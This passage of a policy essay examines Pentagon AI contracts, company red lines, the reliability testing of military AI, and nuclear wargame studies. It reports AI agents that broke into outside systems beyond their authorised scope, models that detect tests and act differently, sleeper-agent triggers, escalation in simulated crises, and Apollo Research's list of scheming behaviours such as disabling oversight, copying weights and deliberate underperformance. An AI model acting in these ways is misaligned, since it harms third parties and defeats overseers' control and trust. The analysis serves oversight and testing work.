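The Pentagon still insists on all lawful uses, and Anthropic has kept its two limits. On CNBC, Michael said that Anthropic's terms also prohibit "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, which is much broader than the two restrictions in the court record. The public can now check such claims against sworn statements and the negotiators' own emails, which would almost certainly have stayed private without the lawsuits.

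The designation also raises the expected cost of refusing for other suppliers. Google lost the contracts it turned down in 2018, but nobody cut it off from its other customers. If a company gives up a contract worth V, and the government designates it with probability q, which would cost it L in other business, the expected cost of refusing is V + qL.

Anthropic's contract had a ceiling of $200 million. Suppose a similar company expects to lose $3 billion (L) if it is designated, and puts the chance of that at 10%. The expected cost of refusing is then $200 million + 0.1 × $3 billion, or $500 million, of which $300 million comes from the threat of designation. The $3 billion and 10% are invented, and a company with mostly civilian customers may well choose a lower L after seeing how Anthropic fared. For a start-up that sells only to the military, L is close to the value of the whole company,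 so even a small chance of designation may make it accept the Pentagon's terms.

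## How far company promises and contract terms hold

Within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, OpenAI announced an agreement that it said protected Anthropic's two limits and added a third. Whether OpenAI achieved more than Anthropic depends on what the agreement's wording requires.

Suppose a company promises that its model will not profile a country's own citizens. It can make that promise in four forms:

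- a usage policy, which it publishes for its customers
- a safety framework, in which it says how it will test its models and what it will do if they become dangerous
- a contract term, which it negotiates with one customer
- a joint public pledge, which it signs together with its competitors

The US government already has a standard for promises by companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which vets foreign deals for security risks, can accept only agreements that are effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A former negotiator for the committee explains this standard in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire). Governments can check for much the same qualities by asking who can change a commitment, who can see a breach, who can enforce the commitment, and what the remedy is.

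| Commitment | Who can change it | Who can see a breach | Who can enforce it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The company, at any time | Whoever runs the model | The company, if it controls access | Cutting off the customer |
| Safety framework | The company, at any time | Mostly the company's own staff | The company's board | Seldom more than bad publicity |
| Contract term | Both parties together | The customer, and the supplier if it has access | Either party | Ending the contract, or a legal claim |
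| Joint public pledge | The signatories, any of whom can leave | Whoever the companies let in | Nobody | Bad publicity |

A contract term holds best, because the company cannot drop it on its own. But usually only the two parties can enforce it, so the citizens in the example have no say if the agency and the supplier both prefer to ignore a breach.

### Promises that companies changed on their own

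Between January 2024 and February 2026, four leading developers loosened a commitment that they had made in public.

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words without announcing it. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. OpenAI explained the change only after The Intercept noticed it. The company said the old wording had left it unclear whether customers could do useful work such as defending software against hackers, which was a fair reason to narrow the ban.

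Meta's licence for Llama, its open-weight model, also prohibited military use. In early November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on an older version of Llama. Meta called this unauthorised but could not take the files back, so the ban restrained only users who were willing to obey it. Days later, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

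Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms. In February 2025, Google replaced these bans with general commitments to human oversight and international law. The bans had lasted six years and eight months, longer than any of the other three promises but shorter than the decades that armed forces often keep equipment in service.

Anthropic had pledged in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under a version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the same day. The framework covers what Anthropic builds rather than what its customers do, so the change did not weaken the two limits Anthropic was defending. But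 even the company most willing to lose a contract over its limits gave up another promise because of competition.

None of the four companies needed anyone's consent to change its usage policy. Military planners who rely on such a policy to prevent a model from being used for some task, and citizens who rely on it for protection, therefore depend on the company's future managers as well as its current ones.

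### OpenAI's February clauses

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026 and published extracts the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, which rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The published contract clauses are narrower than these red lines.

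1. General permission. The Pentagon may use the model "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. This is the "any lawful use" term that Anthropic had refused to accept without exceptions.

2. Autonomous weapons. The model will not "independently direct" autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Where no rule requires human control, this clause prohibits nothing. The Pentagon's loosely worded directive may not require a person to control each strike. The word "independently" also leaves out a model that ranks targets for an officer to approve.

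3. Other high-stakes decisions. The model will not take over decisions for which the same rules require a person's approval. If no rule reserves a decision for a person, a model may make it.

4. Testing. Any AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems must first pass rigorous tests in realistic conditions. The clause takes this duty from the directive on autonomous weapons and cites the version of 25 January 2023.

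5. Intelligence. The Pentagon's handling of "private information" will comply with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, an executive order and its own directives. It will not use the model for "unconstrained monitoring" of such information about Americans. Monitoring under some constraint, however light, appears to pass.

6. Law enforcement. The Pentagon will not use the model for domestic policing except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit.

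If the Pentagon breaks one of the laws listed in its contract with OpenAI, it also breaks the contract, and OpenAI gains a right to end it. But the government still decides what most of the clauses mean, because it writes the directives and is usually the first to judge what is lawful. For example, if the updated weapons directive that Trump ordered in June requires human control in fewer cases, OpenAI's second clause may cover fewer cases too.

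OpenAI says this cannot happen, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text supports that claim only in part. The sentence on testing gives a date for the directive, but the sentence on weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, and people would normally take "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of use. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle the point in OpenAI's favour. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, Rozenshtein said that only releasing the contract could clear up such doubts. He suggested that OpenAI either knew its red lines were "fake" or understood the contract differently from the Pentagon.

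OpenAI has continued to describe the contract in the broader language of its red lines. In July it wrote that its contracts allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That statement omits the contract's word "independently" and its exception for cases where no rule requires human control.

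### The March amendment

Critics soon pointed out that the intelligence clause protected only "private information", which might not include the location, browsing and financial records that anyone can buy from a data broker. Altman went back to Emil Michael, and by Monday 2 March the two sides had agreed to add two sentences. Axios' *Scoop* published them before anyone had formally signed them.

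Under one sentence, consistent with applicable laws, the Pentagon shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the other, the Pentagon states its understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the use of commercially bought personal information.

The amendment makes a difference in the earlier example of ten million profiles. The February contract allowed whatever the law allowed, which probably included buying and combining the records. Under the March text, an agency that deliberately tracks Americans with bought data breaks the contract even if it breaks no law. This restriction goes beyond the law more clearly than any other contract language OpenAI has published.

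The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a different gap. Suppose an agency monitors 1,000 foreigners, each of whom exchanges messages with 20 Americans. It then holds messages from up to 20,000 Americans without having targeted any of them. Intelligence agencies call this incidental collection and regard it as lawful. An agency could ask the model to summarise all the messages and maintain that it had not intentionally put any American under surveillance. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called the word "the get out of jail free card". The Intercept recalls that in 2013 a senator asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "Not wittingly". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that the NSA collected such data routinely.

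Compiling ten million profiles is deliberate, so an agency could not use the word "intentionally" to justify that project. It would have to argue instead that profiling is not "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring", none of which the published text defines. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would count dossiers built from government and commercial databases as surveillance. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but readers can easily check his point about the missing definitions against the text.

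Altman also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services unless the contract was modified again. OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" this, but it does not appear in the two new sentences, and Carson did not believe the contract contained it. OpenAI and the Pentagon could agree to lift the restriction at any time, and Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security lead, wrote that she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

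Mulligan had also wrongly told a member of the public that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyse commercially available data at scale. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency was already buying Americans' phone locations without warrants, with its lawyers' approval. If OpenAI's negotiators shared her belief, that may be why they did not ask for a clause on bought data in February.

### Cloud hosting, filters and cleared staff

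OpenAI's main answer to its critics is that the way it delivers the model makes its red lines enforceable, whatever the contract's wording. It runs the model only in the cloud and keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the software around the model, which includes classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests). Its own engineers and safety researchers, who hold security clearances, help the Pentagon and watch how the system performs. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

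If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI can see how its models are used in classified work, whereas Anthropic told a court that it could not see this for its own models. OpenAI criticises other companies for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work.

Cloud hosting helps enforce OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons much more than its limit on mass surveillance. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a data centre, so OpenAI's models cannot control it. But a drone with a working link could send images to the cloud and receive instructions, and an officer choosing targets at a desk needs only cloud access. Profiling citizens would be done in a data centre anyway. OpenAI seems to recognise this, because it cites cloud hosting to explain why its models cannot power autonomous weapons, but not to explain why they cannot carry out mass surveillance.

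Filters, by contrast, detect a large operation more easily than a small one. Suppose an agency sends one request for each of ten million profiles, and the filter recognises one such request in a thousand. It would still flag about 10,000 requests. At the same detection rate, a single forbidden request to help with one strike would have a 99.9% chance of getting through. This assumes that the filter misses requests at random. If the agency words the job in a way that the filter does not recognise, all ten million requests may pass.

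OpenAI has not published how many employees with security clearances it has in the Pentagon, what they can see or whom they may tell. They would be watching a workforce of about three million, and somebody would have to act on their warnings. Altman told his employees in March that Hegseth would have the final authority over how the Pentagon uses the technology, according to The Intercept, which cites CNBC.

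OpenAI may also have less discretion over its filters than it had in February. The White House memorandum of June requires the government's approval for certain changes, and a stricter filter would plausibly count as one because it makes the system refuse more. Nobody outside the two organisations knows whether they have changed the contract to match the memorandum.

If the Pentagon breaks the terms, OpenAI's stated remedy is to end the contract. That would stop further misuse of OpenAI's models, but the Pentagon could still use a competitor's models in the same way. Like Anthropic, OpenAI would also risk a designation for withdrawing over a limit on use. The threat to leave was probably more believable before the Pentagon had Grok and Gemini on the same networks.

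### The contract papers released in September 2026

The Intercept sued for the contract records under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The lawsuit led the Pentagon to release more than 400 heavily redacted pages on its 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and on later changes to them.

The contracts go beyond the sale of software. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that all four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to join simulated exercises. In return, they could receive test data for military tasks and briefings on military missions and threats. All four contracts mention refining frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks this casts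 doubt on the companies' red lines. The work may still be consistent with them, since an autonomous system can be a supply truck or a program that patches computers. But a company that helps to refine autonomous systems needs to define clearly which ones it will not work on.

The companies also promised to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models. Khlaaf objects that this is a conflict of interest and wants independent assessors instead. The Pentagon needs such warnings from developers because they see new models first, but the conflict becomes serious if the Pentagon has no other source.

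One encouraging sign for enforcement is that OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight", which fits the company's account of its safeguards. Another clause provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands. The Pentagon blacked out the whole oversight section, so the public cannot tell who oversees whom. The documents on Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept had not yet received those companies' papers on classified networks, where one would expect to find it.

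The phrase "minimal refusal rates" caused the sharpest dispute. It appears in P00003, a version of OpenAI's contract that required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models for national security work that rarely refuse requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon signed a separate document on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003 that day.

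The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was labeled "draft". The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon told The Intercept, when asked, that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that answer. Some days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing". He offered to explain how the document had passed several checks, then stopped replying.

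OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the phrase, while the Pentagon denies only that any "active" contract contains it. If OpenAI had signed the phrase on 6 February and the two sides had removed it three weeks later, the Pentagon's denial would still be true, but OpenAI's claim that it never agreed to such language would be false. OpenAI's account may well be right, since two drafts can have the same number and officials sometimes send the wrong file. The version signed on 6 February would show whether OpenAI agreed to the phrase, but The Intercept had not received it when it published. In the contract of 27 February, the Pentagon has blacked out all the text under the same heading.

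Even an agreed phrase such as "minimal refusal" would need interpreting. Khlaaf reads it to mean few safeguards or none. But an army could reasonably want a model that answers lawful questions of the kind the public version of ChatGPT declines, such as how to rank enemy fighters for air strikes. A refusal rate also depends on which requests are tested. A model that refuses 1% of lawful requests and 99% of unlawful ones would meet the Pentagon's needs and stay within the red lines, but the released text does not distinguish lawful requests from unlawful ones.

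### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the newest joint pledge, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has almost nothing to do with contracts. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They signed after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

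The signatories state that each company should have four layers of control, which Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026) sets out:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they follow their developers' intentions, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking systems "in unintended ways".
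2. An internal team that checks the controls and gets problems fixed.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

These are sensible things to ask of a company. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them.

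Nothing obliges the companies to create one. The former negotiator in Homeland Security News Wire points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that a government lawyer would strike both words from a binding agreement. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards. He finds the text less detailed than the voluntary commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories named no common auditor or testing method. A critic quoted in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* says they also left terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. Trump called the document "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start", and the text allows for turning its measures into law later.

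Townhall, which favours the Accord, argues that the market will enforce it, because a company that releases unsafe AI risks lawsuits and lost customers. That may work for some military failures, since a commander whose AI agent broke into the wrong network would presumably complain. It works badly for limits on what the military may use AI for, because the Pentagon is the customer and it dropped the supplier that insisted on such limits.

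None of the four layers mentions military use. Developers that followed them might give the Pentagon better models, such as agents less likely to leave the network they are working on. But a cyber attack that an officer orders is not hacking "in unintended ways", and the Accord leaves surveillance and targeting to other rules. The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, so the pledge does not cover Palantir, the main integrator, or Microsoft and Amazon, two of the companies that host models on classified networks.

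### What voluntary commitments have achieved

Company promises have still had some effect. Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract partly because of its principles, and Microsoft enforced its rules when it cut off services to an Israeli unit. Anthropic's two limits applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude for more than a year, with the Pentagon's agreement.

The March amendment is the clearest success. Critics compared OpenAI's red lines with its published clauses, and the Pentagon accepted a restriction on bought data within three days of the signing. Altman admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". A Pentagon official told Axios that the amendment proved the quarrel with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Perhaps the Pentagon thought the new words would restrict it little. Critics could point out the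 gap only because OpenAI had stated a red line and published part of its contract.

A public promise can also give a government grounds to sue. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

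California is suing OpenAI and wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 of these incidents as separate violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The state's demands that OpenAI give up profits and change its practices matter far more. A similar case about a military promise would be harder to bring because the evidence of a breach would probably be on a classified network.

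OpenAI does not claim that its promises are enough. In the principles it published in July, it wrote that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and it backed legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI.

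## What testing can show about reliability

OpenAI's contract requires any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous system to pass rigorous tests in realistic conditions before use. That clause protects people only if tests can establish the system's reliability. Reliability is the probability that a system does what it should, under stated conditions, over a stated number of uses. Armed forces have long estimated this for radars and missiles. It is harder to estimate for general-purpose models, partly because nobody can state all the conditions in advance.

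### From developer tests to monitoring in service

Test and evaluation is the official process for checking whether a military system works and is safe before and after it enters service. For a commercial model, it has four main parts.

1. Developer tests. The company scores the model on benchmarks (standard sets of questions) and has specialists look for dangerous behaviour. The military adds its own laboratory tests, which the Pentagon calls developmental testing, to diagnose faults while they are still cheap to fix.

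2. Operational tests. Real users, such as analysts from the unit that will get the system, do realistic work with it on the networks they will have in the field. A tool that did well in the laboratory may fail here because the connection is slow or because tired analysts accept whatever it produces.

3. Adversarial tests. A "red team" plays the enemy, either in the laboratory or among real users. It may plant a false report, hide instructions in a document that the model will read, or try to talk the model out of its restrictions.

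4. Monitoring in service. Staff keep logs, check samples of the output and report failures. A serious failure should send the system back to the laboratory.

Monitoring matters more for a language model than for a missile, because users keep finding new things to ask it.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose a tester gives a model n tasks and it makes no mistakes. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

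A tester needs 300 trials without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in 100 uses, and about 30,000 to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. If the model fails once during testing, the second figure rises to about 47,000. A model that fails once in 20,000 uses is twice as reliable as the once-in-10,000 standard requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure.

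Whether a model needs an error rate as low as one in 10,000 depends on its use. At 1,000 targets a day, the pace at the start of the war with Iran, a model that misidentified one target in 100 would make ten errors a day for other people to catch, and one that misidentified one in 10,000 would make an error every ten days. An office that drafts memos can tolerate one error in 100, and could confirm that rate in a few days.

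Somebody also has to mark the answers. At five minutes each, 30,000 answers take 2,500 hours, or about 16 people working full time for a month. Software can mark them if each question has a known answer, such as the number of vehicles in a photograph. A second model could grade less definite answers, such as a plan of attack, but somebody would have to test that model too.

Errors build up across an agent's steps much as they do along a chain of programs. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 5,000 attempts. A tester could confirm that 99% success rate by running the whole task 300 times without a failure, or 15,000 steps in all.

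### Why general-purpose models strain the method

This arithmetic assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers can easily lose independence without noticing. If they write 300 scenarios and run each one 100 times, they have 30,000 results, but a model that misunderstands a scenario once will probably misunderstand it again. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the usual statistical correction leaves the equivalent of about 600 independent trials. That is enough to rule out a failure rate above one in 200, but not one above one in 10,000. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares repeated runs of one model to weighing the same steak a hundred times on a scale that reads heavy, which gives a very precise but wrong answer.

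Making tests resemble real use is harder. Users will ask an open-ended model things that no tester thought of, and in war it will face conditions that its training data does not contain, such as new weapons or jammed sensors. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, saw a model fall back on its training data in a set of Napoleonic wargames. France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model advising planners on a future war could likewise repeat what happened in a past one.

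A failure rate measured in testing is an average over many inputs, so it can understate how often a model will fail when an enemy chooses the input. Khlaaf warns in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* of "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. If the trigger appears in one in a million ordinary inputs, 30,000 tests have about a 3% chance of including it, but someone who knows the trigger can use it every time.

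Attacks may also come after testing. Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon cyber official, writes in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* that hackers with stolen credentials could target a deployed system, or the company that tailors it, to change its output. She also worries about insiders, such as a service member who asks a model how to get past security and sell secrets. A suitable safeguard could raise an alarm at that question. These risks are reasons to monitor systems after deployment and to test the safeguards along with the model.

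Strictly speaking, each new version of a model is a different system, so the count of failure-free trials starts again at zero. An agency would have to run 1,000 trials a day to complete 30,000 within the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models. Testers can rerun old tests automatically, which shows whether known faults have come back but is much less useful for finding new ones. Even a small edit can change how a model behaves. Khlaaf attributes Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 to a change xAI made to the model's standing instructions.

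Finally, some models can detect when they are being tested. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), a memorandum from the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that realistic tests for catching misbehaving models are difficult to build and need constant updating, partly because models are getting better at recognising them. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 1% of the time when it classifies the situation as real. Testers would measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

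### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can't test a model in a real nuclear crisis, so they have put models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early experiment. Eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 simulated days. Every day they chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, with ten runs in each of three scenarios, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

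In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of its actions, none of GPT-4's or Claude 2's, and about 7% of those of a GPT-4 version without safety training. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and Rivera and colleagues found no pattern that predicted these jumps. They called the work a proof of concept, and developers have long since replaced all five models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted the design to measure legal and moral risks.

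In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

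Tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale was 175 in open-ended games, the level of nuclear posturing, and 900 in games with a deadline, above a threat of strategic attack. A tester who had tried only the open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 restrained.

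Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. The samples are also small. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, but by the same reasoning as before, its true chance of winning could be as high as 53%.

The game also included random accidents, which replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. A model's country reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned GPT-5.2's less aggressive choices into all-out war the other two times. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 accidents and objects that the totals for each model include their effects. Payne discloses which wars began by accident, and the objection doesn't affect the absence of concessions, but it makes the 95% figure harder to interpret.

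*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single multiple-choice questions instead. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crisis escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered each of the 9,514 resulting prompts five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

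The models' inconsistency is more troubling for reliability. When they answered the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, the answers were split between nuclear and non-nuclear choices. An officer who asks only once will not see this variation. A consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

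The choice of country had a large effect. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most about eight percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), an experiment they cite, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English, an effect that is harder to justify.

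Part of the gap between nuclear use in under 2% of answers and in 95% of games arises because each game includes many choices. Payne's games averaged about 31, counting both sides. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. Reaching 95% would require a chance of about 9% per choice. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of the game, in which each side was trying to win and could see its rival escalate.

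### What the simulations cannot show

League and Dawson suspect that game design explains much of how models behave in wargames. In their own wargame between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, the models found ways out of the crisis, even after Red gained new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when Red was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson admit that a few runs of each version prove little, especially since their models could make any move instead of choosing from a menu. They propose running one fixed model a few hundred times to separate the effect of the goals from the effect of the menu.

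*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that the escalation comes from the training text instead. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. A model trained on such writing may absorb the exaggeration. Both explanations could be right. But even if models escalate only when given an objective or a deadline, that would do little to reassure a military buyer, because commanders give their staff both.

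None of these experiments yields a failure rate, because that would require an agreed right answer and experts disagree about the right move in a nuclear crisis. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide data about models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. Militaries usually combine models and people, with a model summarising reports or drafting options and a staff arguing about them. The experimenters also did not test the systems used on the Pentagon's classified networks, where a model has military instructions, data and tools.

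The experiments can therefore give a buyer good reason to distrust a model's advice, for instance if it changes from one run to the next, but they cannot show that a model is reliable because it does well. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* claims more broadly that no current method can verify whether an advanced model's decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation in military use.

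### Agents that went beyond their authorised scope

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, during cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents built on their models went beyond their authorised scope and broke into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face in July. The companies were testing how well the agents could hack, so some aggression was to be expected. But the agents were using real tools on real networks, so these incidents are better evidence about military cyber operations than any wargame between fictional countries.

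Suppose an officer authorises an attack on one enemy network, and the agent reaches it through a hospital or a company in a neutral country because that is the easiest route. A test that scores only whether the agent reached its target would record a success. Military testers would also need to score where else the agent went, and to build test networks that it cannot leave.

The incidents don't give a failure rate either, because a rate also requires the number of runs. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. Eighty times in 80,000 runs would be one in 1,000, but in 80 million runs it would be one in a million. A military customer should ask for both the number of incidents and the number of runs. The danger also depends on what the agent can reach, since a chatbot that drafts memos and has no tools cannot break into anything.

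### Apollo Research's proposal

Apollo Research wrote its memorandum in 2025, before these incidents, but several of the tests it recommends address the same kind of behaviour. In the memorandum, Pistillo and Stix start from two principles the Pentagon already has, reliability and governability. A reliable model dependably does what its designers built it to do and avoids undesirable behaviour. Governability means operators can disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.

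They concede that no test can positively guarantee reliability. They compare testing to a background check, which looks for reasons to distrust a candidate. Their main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend and hides this from them. They want the Pentagon to test whether a model will:

- disable the software that oversees it
- copy its own parameters to another machine
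- deliberately underperform
- sabotage a task
- secretly report its users to outsiders
- game the measure by which people judge it
- secretly gain access to restricted tools
- lie on purpose

A model might pass all of these tests and still be untrustworthy, so Pistillo and Stix add control evaluations. In these, testers assume the model will try to cause harm and check whether the safeguards would stop it. The safeguards might include a monitor on the model's reasoning, limits on what it can access, or a person's approval for important actions. The red team has to be at least as good at evading the safeguards as the model could be.

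Testing would begin in the laboratory, then move to low-stakes, unclassified work such as document automation. Only models that did well there would advance to more sensitive tasks. If a model behaved suspiciously in the field, testers would return to the laboratory, where they could rerun the situation thousands of times to see what the model might have done next.

Agencies would also set acceptable failure rates before testing began, because officials who have already seen the results may be tempted to call them good enough. The rates would go into the Test and Evaluation Master Plan, the document that sets out how the military will test a system. For warfighting, the acceptable rate might be zero, meaning that testers must observe no failures. Meeting that standard would not prove that the system never fails, because after 3,000 tests without a failure the true rate could still be one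 in 1,000. Pistillo and Stix suggest including these rates in the success criteria for prototype deals such as the July 2025 awards, so that a company whose system fails more often than allowed does not get the follow-on production contract.

Apollo specialises in testing for scheming, so it stands to gain if the Pentagon demands such tests. Its memorandum also contains little about ordinary mistakes, though a model with no hidden goals can still mistake farm trucks for missile launchers. Even for scheming, Pistillo and Stix admit that nobody can yet set a precise threshold. Their case for control evaluations and for standards set in advance holds up even if one doubts that today's models scheme, because a limit on what an agent can access will contain the harm from ordinary mistakes as well as from deceptive plans.

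Civil libertarians may worry about one item on the list, which would fail a model for secretly telling the press about unlawful surveillance. The list does not count openly declining to help as a failure.

### Who can do the testing

Somebody independent needs to judge the results of these tests. The armed services run most operational tests themselves, while the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, oversees the major ones and reports on them to Congress. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had cut the office "in half" in 2025, which she took as a signal that it wanted faster adoption with less rigour. The services can still run their tests, but fewer independent reviewers are left to tell a programme's managers when their system doesn't work.

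The testing workload is probably growing. If three suppliers each release four versions a year and the Pentagon uses each one for six kinds of task, testers have 72 combinations of version and task to check every year.

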